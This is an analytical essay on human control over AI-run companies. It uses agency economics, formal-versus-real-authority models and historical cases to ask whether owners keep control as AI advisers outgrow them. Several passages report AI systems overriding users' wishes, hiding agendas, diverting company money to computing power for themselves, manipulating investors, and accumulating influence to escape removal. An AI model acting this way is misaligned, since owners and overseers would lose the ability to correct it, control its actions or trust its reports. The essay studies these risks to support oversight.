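A few attentive investors can do the checking for everyone else. *Hedge Fund Activism, Corporate Governance, and Firm Performance* (2008), by Alon Brav, Wei Jiang, Frank Partnoy and Randall Thomas, examines activist hedge funds, which buy a minority stake in a company and demand changes. It covers 236 funds and 882 American companies between 2001 and 2006. The funds got all or part of what they wanted in two-thirds of cases. Around the announcement of a fund's involvement, the target's shares rose about 7% more than the market, and the gain didn't reverse over the following year. Payouts to shareholders, operating performance and turnover among chief executives all increased. The funds picked their targets, so the 7% doesn't predict what would happen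 at an average company, but the study shows that owners can intervene in a company's strategy without running it.

Takeovers work in a similar way, because a buyer can profit from a badly run company by replacing its managers. Activism and takeovers both depend on someone seeing a better plan than the current one. If AI managers already run companies about as profitably as anyone knows how, activists and buyers will have little to do, and shareholders who only want money won't need them. Neither activists nor buyers help owners with other goals. If Corrie's AI quietly moved work out of the town, no fund would buy a stake to reverse the decision, because moving the jobs back would lose money.

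Finally, shareholders rely on the law. A manager can go to prison for stealing from them and can lose her savings in court for disloyalty. An AI has no savings and can't go to prison, so a court would have to hold its developer or owners liable instead. Rhee sees a benefit in this, since owners who might have to compensate outsiders for the AI's conduct have a reason to monitor it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes the economics of agency and the common law of agency as robust frameworks for many of the problems that AI agents raise.

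With all these supports in place, estimates of the remaining loss are fairly small. Taylor's is 3%. In *Corporate Governance and Capital Structure Dynamics* (2012), Erwan Morellec, Boris Nikolov and Norman Schürhoff found that agency costs averaging 1.5% of the value of the shares would be enough to explain why companies borrow so little when debt would save them tax. Both figures come from models, and neither is the total loss because each covers only one failing. The losses reduce a company's value, not its growth rate, so they don't compound. But economists calculate them in money, so a company that made its shareholders rich while ignoring everything else they cared about would show no agency cost.

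### Whether a smarter manager would take more

All of this evidence concerns managers about as clever as the people who watch them. A scenario by Paul Christiano started a dispute about whether the losses would grow with a much cleverer manager. He expected machine learning to widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Companies would increasingly raise profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, while advisers manipulated investors into believing they were having an effect on the world. Systems that seek influence might also spread through the economy until people could no longer remove them.

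The economist Robin Hanson answered in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that the large literature on agency does not support predictions of such a disaster. He wrote that it's plausible that agents' gains and owners' losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so a company that produces twice as much also loses about twice as much. Most models in the field already assume perfectly rational agents, which are in a sense infinitely smart, and still predict modest losses. He gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old who needs people to manage her wealth. He thought it far from obvious that she does worse as the available managers become more capable, and suspected that she does better.

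Hanson also listed conditions that the literature has found to make agency problems worse. Owners lose more when they can't see what the agent knows and does, which seems likely with an AI system that handles thousands of transactions a minute. They lose more when agents are unusual and hard to replace, which is less of a problem with AI because anyone with enough computing power can run another copy. Losses are also larger when agents can easily coordinate, which copies of one AI system might do well.

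In *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong replied with examples of real child rulers. Edward V of England lost his throne to his protector, Richard III, who probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lasted 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong thought that economists find modest losses because they study agents whom strong institutions punish, and that agents who can get away with it "betray their principals to the utmost".

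A reader objected that these cases were chosen selectively. Armstrong had noted that advisers deposed many adult emperors too, and the reader argued that if they overthrow children no more often than adults, the gap in ability isn't what causes the overthrows. Armstrong answered that he had mentioned child rulers mainly because Hanson had used one as an example, and neither of them compared the rates. The point about institutions doesn't depend on that comparison. The retired teacher knows far less than the people who run her companies, but auditors, courts and rival investors protect her because they can punish those people. We can infer little from her case about owners whose AI is also more capable than the auditors.

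Carlier and Davidson reviewed the economics and concluded that it doesn't contradict Christiano's scenario but isn't very informative about it either. Christiano told them that he didn't expect unusually large agency rents, meaning what an agent gains beyond the minimum needed to hire it. He expected AI systems to collect ordinary rents and later use the influence they had accumulated for their own ends. Agency models don't cover that later use. If a bodyguard buys a gun with his wages and shoots his employer, the agency rent is still only whatever part of his wages exceeded the minimum needed to hire him.

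Carlier and Davidson also searched at length, and consulted several specialists, for models in which the owner is less rational than the agent. They found two. The standard models assume that courts enforce contracts and that the owner knows every action open to the agent. The second assumption rules out an AI doing something nobody had thought of. Small changes in the assumptions also change the results a great deal, so a finding about salesmen on commission may not apply to an AI that buys companies.

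Hanson disagreed, answering that critics can complain about unproven assumptions in any theory and that real employers already face plenty of surprises from their employees. He also said he had never called the literature strong evidence against the scenario, and had only put the burden of argument on people who think AI is radically different. Putting the burden there seems fair for the next few years, while AI systems work inside companies that people can still inspect. The case for it is weaker when owners understand neither the work nor the systems that check it, because economists have hardly studied principals in that position.

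Direct experiments are more useful here than further argument about the models. A comment under Hanson's post reports one from 2023, by S. Phelps and R. Ranson, in which agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the wishes of the person they were shopping for. Developers have since replaced both AI models, and we can't tell from a small shopping task how much an AI manager would cost a company, but the experiment shows that this conflict can arise without a human employee.

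### The aristocrats and the leak

The machine-learning researcher Beren Millidge has made the fullest case that owning everything at the start wouldn't keep people in control, even in a peaceful economy. His main example is the landed aristocracy. At the start of the Industrial Revolution, landowners held most of the capital in the typical European society and dominated its politics. Within one or two centuries they had little influence, though many of their descendants lived more comfortably than their ancestors had.

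Part of his explanation is that the form of capital changed. Factories, mines and railways earned far more than farmland, and the people who built them could start with one small loan and reinvest the profits. Landowners couldn't keep up by investing in the whole economy, because most of the growth went to new firms, and nobody could buy shares in businesses that didn't exist yet. Modern investors have the same problem, since a stock-market index leaves out nearly every start-up.

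Landowners also couldn't charge for profits they couldn't estimate. They knew what a field would yield, so they could set a rent that took almost everything the tenant produced beyond what he needed to live on. But they didn't know what a cotton mill would earn on the same land, so the mill owner paid an ordinary rent and kept the difference. Millidge calls this kind of loss "leakage" and expects AI agents to gain from it when their human owners can't tell what the agents' work is worth.

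If owners lose a fraction *p* of their share to newcomers in each round of investment, they keep (1 − *p*)^*n* of it after *n* rounds, so even small losses compound. At 1% a round, they have 37% left after 100 rounds. Millidge thought the actual loss was much larger, since established owners today probably capture less than half of the new value. At 50% a round, they would have 0.1% left after ten rounds. Faster growth also shortens the time between rounds.

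The calculation assumes that people never recover any of the share they lose. Suppose instead that they lose 1% of their share each round, but a tax returns 4% of what the newcomers hold. The human share then settles at 4/(1 + 4), or 80%. So steady losses eventually take nearly everything only if people can't recover part of what they lose, through taxes or otherwise, and whether they can depends on politics.

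Millidge argued that shareholders already control very little, because managers know the company from inside and concentrate on it, while an investor with shares in many companies has little reason to study any one of them. He thinks ownership mostly protects investors against the worst abuses. The evidence on dismissals and activist funds suggests that he somewhat understates shareholders' power. But that power depends on supports that AI could weaken, and he expects AI managers to be faster, better informed and better coordinated than human ones.

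The usual reply to the leakage argument is that an AI without property rights, unlike a mill owner, can't receive the wealth that leaks. If Corrie's AI finds a bargain the sisters would have missed, the profit goes to Corrie, which they own. If it misses the bargain, the money goes to customers or to another company that people own. Leakage would then only move wealth from some people to others. Millidge's argument depends on AI agents that keep their own earnings, and he conceded that there's little direct economic incentive to build those when obedient ones are more useful. He expected them to come from mistakes, from hostile people, or from companies granting their systems a little more autonomy each year, and competition could drive only the last of these.

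One reader of Millidge's essay imagined an industrial revolution in which the aristocrats owned a share of the capital, and the same share of industrialists and workers devoted themselves to making the aristocrats richer. Those aristocrats would have known what a mill was worth and would have owned many of the new ones. Aligned AI would put human owners in that position, so on this view Millidge's argument depends on alignment failing.

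An AI can, however, control resources it doesn't own. It could spend a company's money on more computing power for itself, or work through a person who lends it a bank account. The law may also change. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) describes growing support for letting AI systems own property, sign contracts and sue. In June 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined "non-human corporations" in the *Financial Times*. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues for letting AIs make contracts and hold property, partly to make people safer. An AI that could hold property could also keep what it diverted from a company.

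Trammell reaches a nearly opposite conclusion from Millidge about who ends up with the money. New fortunes have gone largely to founders and early employees, which has kept people who were already rich from ending up with everything. Once AI can found companies, he expects that source of turnover to disappear, because the entrepreneurs will be capital that somebody owns and bequeaths. Almost all wealth would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or to those of their heirs who saved the most and invested for the long run.

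Trammell illustrates the scale with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. For American incomes before redistribution, it is 0.42. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital did equally well, it would rise to about 0.75, the current figure for wealth. Company shares are more concentrated still, and Trammell considers 0.95 possible. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Inequality on the scale Trammell describes would concentrate power to an extreme degree, but people would still hold that power.

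A commenter under *Capital in the 22nd Century* who had worked on the disempowerment paper objected that AI will have the information advantage and that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero, as Millidge argued. They added that economists treat people's preferences as fixed, although culture shapes them. If AI produces most of that culture, the heirs might own everything and still get their goals from AI.

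Trammell also expects that in an economy without wages, a family that spends its fortune can hardly ever rebuild it. He therefore expects the rich to restrict their heirs with trusts that forbid quick spending, and perhaps with AI agents that follow a fixed policy. Such a trust would still serve a goal that a person chose, but if it bound the heirs permanently, no living person could change that goal.

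## When the adviser knows more than the person who decides

Fama and Jensen's split between proposing and approving protects owners only if the people who approve can tell a good proposal from a bad one. If everything Corrie's directors know about supermarket lamps comes from the managing director, they keep formal authority over her plans, but she has the real authority.

An AI that draws up strategies for a board would be in the managing director's position, with a bigger information advantage over the directors. The board could keep the formal right to decide while the AI in effect made the decisions.

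### A model of the right to decide

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) worked out what the right to decide is worth to someone who may know less than her adviser. In their model, a principal, such as a board, has an agent who looks into several possible projects and proposes one. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and some would do serious damage, so doing nothing is better than picking one blindly.

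The principal and the agent can both spend effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The principal learns the value of every project with probability *E*, and otherwise she learns nothing. The agent succeeds with probability *e*. The principal's best project would earn her *B*. The agent may prefer a different project, and on average his favourite earns her only a share *a* of *B*. If *a* is 1, his favourite is always as good for her as her own.

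Suppose the principal has formal authority. When she knows the projects, she picks her best one and earns *B*, whatever the agent proposed. When only the agent knows them, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because she can't name anything better and *aB* is more than nothing. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and in their model it is the sensible thing to do. When neither of them knows, nothing happens. Leaving out the cost of her effort, she can expect

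*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eaB*.

If the agent has formal authority, he chooses his favourite whenever he knows the projects, and he takes up her suggestion when only she knows them. She can then expect

*eaB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*.

Suppose Corrie's board understands the options in 10% of cases and its AI understands them in 90%, so *E* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.9, and let *B* be 100. Suppose also that neither changes its effort when the right to decide passes from one to the other. Even when the board holds that right, it follows the AI's proposal in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases. It decides 10% from its own knowledge, and in the other 9% neither knows enough to act.

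| Share *a* of the best result that the AI's choice yields | Board has the right to decide | AI has the right to decide | Value of the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 82.9 | 82 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 46 | 4.5 |

The value of the right is always *Ee*(1 − *a*)*B*, because it matters only when both sides know the options and want different ones.

### What approval is worth to a board

If the AI wanted exactly what the board wants, the board could expect 91. At *a* = 0.5, it gets 46 when the AI decides alone, a loss of 45. Keeping the right to decide recovers 4.5, or a tenth of the loss. The board also understands a tenth of the cases, and these two fractions match whatever numbers go into the model, because the board can use its approval to correct for the AI's preferences only when it knows enough about the case.

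The directors would gain more from understanding more cases than from any rule about who signs. If they understood 20% of cases instead of 10%, they would gain 5.5 at *a* = 0.5, more than the whole right to decide was worth. But learning more is worth less as the adviser improves. One more percentage point of understanding is worth 0.55 to the board when *e* is 0.5 and *a* is 0.9, 0.19 when *e* rises to 0.9, and 0.02 when both are 0.99. Directors with other things to do will therefore reasonably study the proposals less as the AI gets better. Real authority can pass to the AI this way without pressure from rivals or a mistake by anyone.

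The number of proposals matters too. Aghion and Tirole extended the model to a superior with many subordinates, who can give each one less attention. Suppose Corrie's directors have to spread the effort that lets them understand 10% of cases over ten times as many proposals, and so understand only 1% of them. The AI then decides 89% of cases, and at *a* = 0.5 the right to decide is worth 0.45 per proposal. Directors may also keep quiet about what they do notice. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the aviation term "authority gradient" for a gap in capability, experience or rank so wide that it hinders communication, and less experienced people stop voicing concerns.

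Aghion and Tirole gave two main reasons for handing over formal authority as well. An agent whom nobody can overrule tries harder to learn about the projects and is more willing to take the job. Neither reason applies easily to software, which doesn't put in less effort when a board overrules it. Under their model, a company therefore has little reason to stop requiring board approval, apart from the time that review takes. On this account, competition could leave people with very little real authority even though they keep formal authority over everything.

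How much real control the owner keeps depends on the level of decision, because *E* and *e* differ from one decision to the next. The sisters know far better than any adviser how much profit they would give up to keep a job in the town. Aghion and Tirole expected principals to keep the decisions they know well from experience. They also observed that head offices usually keep long-term investment and bargaining with unions, while divisions handle manufacturing and purchasing. Their model is therefore fairly reassuring about final ends, where the owner has the information, but less so about objectives. Whether £2 million is an ambitious profit target or an easy one depends on costs and rivals, which the AI knows more about.

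*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) also finds that the trust needed to delegate depends on the decision. A person will prefer to hand over every possible decision only if she defers to the agent completely. This means that whenever she learns the agent expects something to be worth at least a certain amount, she comes to expect that too. Handing over only decisions of a particular kind requires less deference, so the sisters can let the AI buy diodes without accepting its opinion of the town.

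An uninformed board can also get information by withholding its approval. Aghion and Tirole mention this in a footnote, for cases where the principal can check what the agent tells her. Even if she doesn't know which project is best, she can refuse to approve any project until the agent has proved that it isn't the harmful one. Corrie's board could reject every plan that doesn't come with a checkable list of the jobs it keeps in the town. This works for jobs, which people can count, but much less well for a goal such as "stay a company that commuters trust".

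The model assumes that the agent's favourite is better for the principal than nothing. If it instead harms her on average, with *a* at −0.5, an AI with formal authority would leave the board with −44. A board that recognised the danger would reject everything it didn't understand and get 10, so the right to decide would be worth 54. If the directors kept approving because they believed the AI meant well, they would get −30.5. The right to refuse is most valuable when the adviser is bad and the board already knows it.

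### Advice from someone who wants something else

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the adviser proposes a project and the principal accepts or rejects it. Often, though, an owner asks for a figure and then decides for herself. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies what an informed adviser reveals in this case when his interests differ from those of the person he advises. He reports only a range that contains the truth, and the ranges can be finer the more closely their interests agree.

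Suppose the right budget for advertising supermarket lamps is equally likely to be any figure from nothing to £1 million. Only the AI knows the right figure, and it would like to spend £50,000 more than is right for the sisters. If they believed its exact figures, it would add £50,000 to each one. They would expect this and subtract £50,000, so it would add more, and soon the sisters could learn nothing from its figures.

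Vaguer advice can still be believable. If the harm from an error is proportional to its square, then in the most informative arrangement the AI reports one of three ranges: under £133,000, £133,000 to £467,000, or above £467,000. The sisters then spend the midpoint of the reported range, which is £67,000, £300,000 or £733,000. If the right budget is £100,000, the AI would like £150,000. Claiming the middle range would get it £300,000, which is further from £150,000 than £67,000 is, so it truthfully reports the lowest range. If the AI wanted only £10,000 more than the right budget, seven ranges would be possible. If it wanted at least £250,000 more, the sisters would learn nothing from its advice.

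Asking for advice and then deciding may therefore be worse than letting the adviser decide. If the AI set the budget itself, it would overspend by £50,000 every time. If the sisters act on the three ranges, their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about £126,000. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed more generally that a principal does better by delegating to an informed agent than by asking for advice, provided the conflict of interest isn't too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. The sisters should delegate unless the AI would overspend by more than about £289,000, in which case they should ignore it and spend £500,000 every time.

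This reason to give up formal authority has nothing to do with speed, and competition would reward owners who acted on it. Dessein also found that keeping a veto usually makes the principal worse off, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An adviser who expects a veto may propose what will pass instead of what he knows to be best, and then the owner loses some of the adviser's knowledge. The Aghion and Tirole figures, in which the right to decide never had negative value, leave out this effect because they hold the agent's behaviour fixed.

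Economists disagree about how strong the case is for letting a better-informed adviser decide. Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, argued that the case for delegating rather than keeping a veto fails in a reasonable model. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* adds that experts choose what to learn. An expert who will make the decision learns which choice is best for himself. If he can only advise, he knows the decision-maker will discount that self-interested information, so under some conditions he instead learns things that are equally useful to both.

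For owners of AI, how far the AI's goals differ from their own matters more than which of these rules they choose. An AI biased towards spending only £1,000 more on advertising than the sisters want is barely a problem under any rule. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation*, most present AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though faulty alignment can still lead them to act in undesirable ways. The paper predicts that hidden agendas will become more common once agents act for many different people, companies and other agents.

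The conflict can also arise because the owner has unusual preferences. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models people who can decide for themselves, learn more first, or let a generative AI choose. The AI sometimes errs on a particular problem but isn't biased overall. People with more atypical preferences are less likely to delegate to it because it suits them less well. Two sisters who would give up profit to keep a factory in their home town are atypical owners, so they have more reason than most to decide for themselves. But they need to know that the AI suits them less well, and the model also considers people who misjudge this because they expect the AI to choose as a human would, or as they would.

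### What an approval rate can show

Counting how often people accept, change or reject an AI's proposals seems a natural way to measure who is deciding. People who accept nearly everything may only be rubber-stamping, while frequent rejections seem to show that people are still in charge.

In the simplest version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the principal knows the options with probability *E*, and she and the agent prefer the same project with probability *a*. She rejects a proposal only when she knows the options and prefers another, so she approves a fraction 1 − *E*(1 − *a*) of the proposals she receives. A high approval rate is therefore hard to interpret, because it can result from shared preferences or from her not knowing the options.

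| How often the owner understands the options | Approval rate if the AI shares her preference 90% of the time | Approval rate if it shares her preference 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 95% |
| 50% | 95% | 75% |
| 100% | 90% | 50% |

An owner might approve 95% of her AI's proposals because she reviews them carefully and they are good, or because she knows too little to notice that half of them go against her interests. The approval rate shows that review seldom changes a decision, but not why. Rejections also differ in importance, since one refusal in a hundred may be what keeps a factory in its town.

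A company could tell the two explanations apart by planting some proposals it knows are bad. If the directors catch one in ten of these, and the planted proposals are about as hard to spot as the AI's own bad ones, *E* is roughly 0.1. A 95% approval rate then implies that the AI goes against the board about half the time.

Aghion and Tirole also warned that counts of how often a superior overrules an agent need correcting for self-censorship, because an agent doesn't propose what he knows his superior will reject. If Corrie's AI has learned that the sisters never agree to move jobs abroad, it may stop suggesting that. The sisters would then still have real authority over where the factory is, even though they approved every plan they saw. Changes to a proposal are somewhat better evidence than approvals, since an owner who halves a budget must have had a reason, but an owner who only rewrites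 the introduction may have understood little of the plan.

People's private use of AI offers some evidence of how they defer to it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, which is made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers work. They looked for conversations that could distort users' picture of reality, replace their value judgements with the AI's, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk, distorting a user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. All three risks were more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships.

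In some of these conversations, people repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic partner and appeared to send the AI's messages word for word or nearly so. A few later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". An approval rate would have counted each of those messages as a success.

Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Because developers use human feedback to train AI, a system may learn to win approval without its advice coming any closer to what the user wants. Sharma and colleagues found that even a model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes rated the more disempowering answer higher.

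The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't explain the rise, and the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. They mostly measured potential harm, because they saw single conversations and seldom what people did next. They also stressed that deferring to somebody isn't harmful in itself. A consumer asking about her marriage is in a very different position from a board with lawyers and a finance director, so the one-in-a-thousand figure is weak evidence of how often directors defer.

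Their argument about competition does apply to companies. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with fully autonomous AI. If teams whose human members mostly accept the AI's suggestions are faster or better than people working alone, they will win the work, even if what they produce expresses their members' values less well. Competition would then favour people who defer to AI, even though they formally make every decision.

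### An adviser of one's own

The sisters could hire a second AI to check the first. Ryan Greenblatt gave this reply in the 2025 exchange about the disempowerment paper. He expected people to ask AI systems what different ways of running an organisation would lead to, and to choose another way if the answer was that people would lose all their power. An owner could let AI run the whole company and ask only now and then whether she was losing control of it. Greenblatt found it hard to believe that very powerful people would never ask for advice before their own organisations had deluded them. He accepted that many people might be deluded, but he expected at least some to keep their power and thought the courts could deal with organisations that went astray.

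In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a loyal adviser raises *E*. If it lets the sisters understand 80% of cases instead of 10%, their expected result at *a* = 0.5 rises from 50.5 to 89, and the managing AI's proposals determine the outcome in only 18% of cases. Even if following the adviser earned them 90 where their best option would have earned 100, their expected result would still be 81. A copy of the managing AI with the same preferences would help much less, because it would recommend the same plans.

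Jan Kulveit answered that Greenblatt assumed more individual control than even today's leaders have. In his view, chief executives and prime ministers partly serve their institutions' goals, such as a company's growth or a state's power. They also avoid doing outrageous harm to the people they are supposed to serve, pursue some wishes of their own and respond to pressure. A leader gets status and money in return for her loyalty to the institution. Much of this bargain is unconscious, so she sincerely believes she is doing what's best. An adviser that was perfectly loyal to such a leader would help her pursue the institution's existing goals.

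This description comes from experience, and Kulveit offered no measurements. It fits a hired managing director better than the sisters, who could sell Corrie tomorrow without having to explain themselves to anyone. But most large companies have no owners like them. When pension funds own a company, the people who would consult the adviser are themselves managers of some institution. Greenblatt, answering a similar point from David Krueger, asked why institutions that work badly would take power away from people altogether, when they usually move it from some people to others.

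Kulveit also doubted that the adviser would be loyal. His impression was that today's AI systems aren't aligned to individual users and that nobody seriously aims for that. He imagined an AI that politely confirms its user's fear of gradual disempowerment and tells him he would have to reform the government. It then declines to advise him on anything that might destabilise the government, because that would be illegal and the AI's overseers are watching, and offers mental health advice instead.

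Experiments in *Behavioural feasible set* bear on this limit. The paper distinguishes what a supplier fixes in training from what a customer can change with instructions. In one experiment, AI models chose between two defensible options in each of 20 business scenarios. In one scenario, contamination in a company's food was rising but still below the legal limit, and the company could either keep producing or stop and find the cause. The models then faced the same choices under pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors.

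Meta's Llama reversed its preference for the cautious option in 67% of cases before its final training and in 9% after it. That training teaches a model to follow instructions and observe its developer's values. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini reversed in 25% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in 2%. When the welfare of outsiders was at stake, gpt-5-mini reversed in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%.

In the second experiment, the two versions of Llama ranked shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight decisions, including one about relocating a facility. The version without the final training put shareholders first 69% of the time, compared with 28% for the trained version. The share for customers rose from 8% to 42%. An owner who takes advice from such a model also takes on its ranking of these groups, which neither she nor her board chose.

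The results support Kulveit only in part. A model that won't drop food safety to satisfy impatient shareholders may be giving good advice, and owners don't usually need to compromise food safety to keep control of their companies. The models were small, the pressure came in short prompts, and developers have since released much stronger systems. An owner could also switch suppliers or run a model she has trained herself. But the experiments do show that a customer can't always override her supplier's choices with instructions, and the sisters would find this out only if they happened to ask for something the supplier had ruled out.

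A loyal AI adviser might not be enough either. Another participant in the exchange suggested that companies will build AI with the abilities that sell, which may not include noticing a slow loss of control whose effects take decades to appear. Greenblatt made an exception for collective action problems, where even a well-advised owner would need her rivals to hold back.

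## Whether speed and complexity reach the level of goals

An owner with a loyal adviser may understand a decision perfectly and still make it too late, or may give instructions that don't cover what happens next. Delay and incomplete instructions are common reasons for expecting companies with human oversight to lose to companies without it. These reasons clearly apply to execution, but it is less obvious that they apply to goals.

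### A minute for each decision

Suppose the AI at Corrie Lamps makes 10,000 decisions a day about prices, purchases and replies to customers. Spending a minute checking each one would take about 167 hours a day, so Corrie would need 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Each decision would also be delayed until someone checked it, while a rival that skipped the checks could act immediately.

Revising the objective takes much less time than checking. If the sisters and three directors meet for a full working day four times a year, they spend a combined 160 hours on it, less than one day of checking takes. The AI keeps selling lamps under the old objective until they give it a new one, so work doesn't stop during the meetings.

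Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, make a similar distinction for armed forces. They warn that human approval in fast combat can become a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept". They think explicit human approval may matter more for severe or escalatory attacks than for every small engagement. They still want a human backstop, because a minor AI mistake could otherwise set off a "flash war" of reprisals before anyone had time to intervene.

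They take the name from the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. During the fall, an automatic rule paused trading in a major futures contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. People had no time to deliberate during the pause, but they had chosen the rule in advance. Owners can likewise set limits on spending or prices in advance. They can also step in occasionally to adjust an automated process, which *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* calls "intervening use".

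### When the old objective goes out of date

Working under an old objective costs a company little only while the objective is still roughly right. Suppose events that make Corrie's objective wrong happen at random, and the directors notice and correct the error at their next quarterly meeting. If *x* is the average number of these events between meetings, the company spends a fraction 1 − (1 − e^(−*x*))/*x* of its time under an out-of-date objective. Suppose also that an out-of-date objective costs Corrie a fifth of its £2 million profit while it lasts.

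| How often the right objective changes | Share of time under an out-of-date objective | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Once in ten years | 1% | £5,000 |
| Once a year | 12% | £46,000 |
| Ten times a year | 63% | £253,000 |
| Every week | 92% | £369,000 |

If the right objective changes once a year, Corrie's slow meetings cost it about 2% of its profit. If AI speeds up the whole economy tenfold, the right objective might change ten times a year, and the cost would rise to an eighth of its profit. Monthly meetings would halve that loss, but people can't meet and think ten times faster to keep up with their markets.

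How often the objective needs revising also depends on how the sisters word it. A target of £2 million is wrong as soon as a tariff raises the price of diodes. "Earn what you can while keeping the factory in the town" would still work after most tariffs, but then the AI chooses the figure. Owners can therefore avoid much of the harm from slow revision by stating a more general goal and leaving the specific targets to AI. Competition could lead people to hand over numerical targets without affecting their reasons for having a company, which probably belong in the table's first row.

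Delay does more harm when a decision can't wait for the next meeting. If a rival goes bankrupt and the administrator wants bids by six o'clock, the old objective may not settle whether Corrie should double in size. The sisters could authorise bids up to some limit in advance, but only for opportunities they had thought of.

### Meetings at human speed

David Krueger thinks organizations that delay even their most important decisions will lose out to competitors. In the 2025 exchange about the disempowerment paper, he predicted that once AI can simulate a human meeting in seconds, it will be "organizational suicide" to spend hours or weeks letting people reach an informed decision. Ryan Greenblatt replied that handing decisions to AI was fine, and that the question was who ultimately gets to spend the profits.

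Krueger's prediction is convincing for decisions that come up every hour, and the table shows how it could extend to objectives in a very fast economy. For final ends, it also requires the simulated meeting to reach the same conclusion as the real one would have. An AI that knows the sisters well could probably predict their views on a new logo. But if it predicts whether they would accept a smaller income to save forty jobs, they can check its answer only by thinking about the question themselves, and they may not have a view until they have talked about it.

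Conflict between hackers and defenders is a good place to look for this pressure, because the work is digital and the rivals are in constant contact. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) considers how AI might change 48 claimed characteristics of this conflict. Individual actions such as scanning a network already happen so fast that AI will hardly speed them up, but it should speed up slower technical work, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing patches.

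Lohn expects operations and strategy to stay slower for as long as people want to control the agents that work for them. Even handing these decisions to superhuman machines might not remove the delay, because somebody still has to find out what the people affected want, and their preferences vary and are often unstated. This suggests that setting goals takes some minimum amount of time, however fast computers become.

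But Lohn thinks the pace of strategy also depends on how brazen decision-makers are and how willing they are to delegate. Fear that an adversary will gain by delegating its strategy to AI may push an organisation to do the same, perhaps more than real improvements in AI do. A government or company that cares what people want has to take time to find out, but a less scrupulous rival can skip this step. Lohn calls these assessments preliminary, and he supports them with argument, not measurements of how long such decisions take.

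Some of the delay comes from procedures that people could change without giving up any goal. Defenders often need approval to wipe an infected computer or buy a new tool. Lohn suggests letting staff make tactical decisions themselves and writing purchase approvals that automatically cover later versions of an approved product. A slow organisation may therefore seem to face a choice between human control and survival when it only needs to require fewer approvals.

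### Orders that state an intent

Armies faced this problem long before computers. In *mission command*, a commander tells subordinates what he wants to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. The Prussian army developed the practice in the nineteenth century, after Napoleon crushed its rigidly controlled forces at Jena and Auerstedt in 1806. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, led armies too large and spread out for one headquarters to direct closely. In 1869 he instructed senior commanders to order no more than was strictly necessary.

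The war against France in 1870 showed the advantage of commanders acting without waiting for orders. At Spicheren on 6 August, a Prussian division commander attacked a strong French position, mistaking it for a rearguard. Other Prussian commanders heard the guns and marched to help on their own initiative, while nearby French divisions failed to arrive in time, and the Prussians won. The comparison is imperfect because the German states also had more men in the field and better artillery, but an army that waited for instructions would probably have lost that day.

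Prussia's leaders still decided what its wars were for. After Prussia defeated Austria at Königgrätz in 1866, King Wilhelm wanted to press on and take Austrian territory. His chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, wanted Austria as a possible future ally and persuaded him to accept a moderate peace. Military rivalry had forced the army to let a divisional commander choose where to attack, but it did not force the king to delegate the terms of peace. This historical case strongly supports the view that competition forces people to hand over only execution.

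It also shows that subordinates' initiative can change their superiors' decisions. A divisional commander's mistaken attack at Spicheren upset Moltke's plan to trap the French with three armies and changed the strategy of the campaign. Other officers have even settled political questions. In December 1812, General Yorck, who commanded the Prussian corps fighting for Napoleon against Russia, signed a truce with the Russians without his king's permission. The king disowned him at first, but within three months Prussia was at war with France.

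In September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army blew up a stretch of railway near Mukden, blamed the Chinese, and used the explosion as a pretext to occupy Manchuria. The government in Tokyo tried to limit the fighting and failed. The cabinet fell in December, and Japan recognised a puppet state in Manchuria the following year.

Mission command expects a subordinate to serve his commander's intent, but Yorck and the Kwantung officers pursued aims of their own, and their superiors found it easier to accept the result than to reverse it. The risk that an AI will do the same depends mostly on intent alignment, but it grows as people become further removed from the AI's work. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that an AI research project in which no person ever inspects the AI's decisions or code "risks drifting away from its commander's intent". Prussian officers had years of common training,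 so a general could guess what a distant colonel would do. An AI's owners know far less about how it will interpret their instructions.

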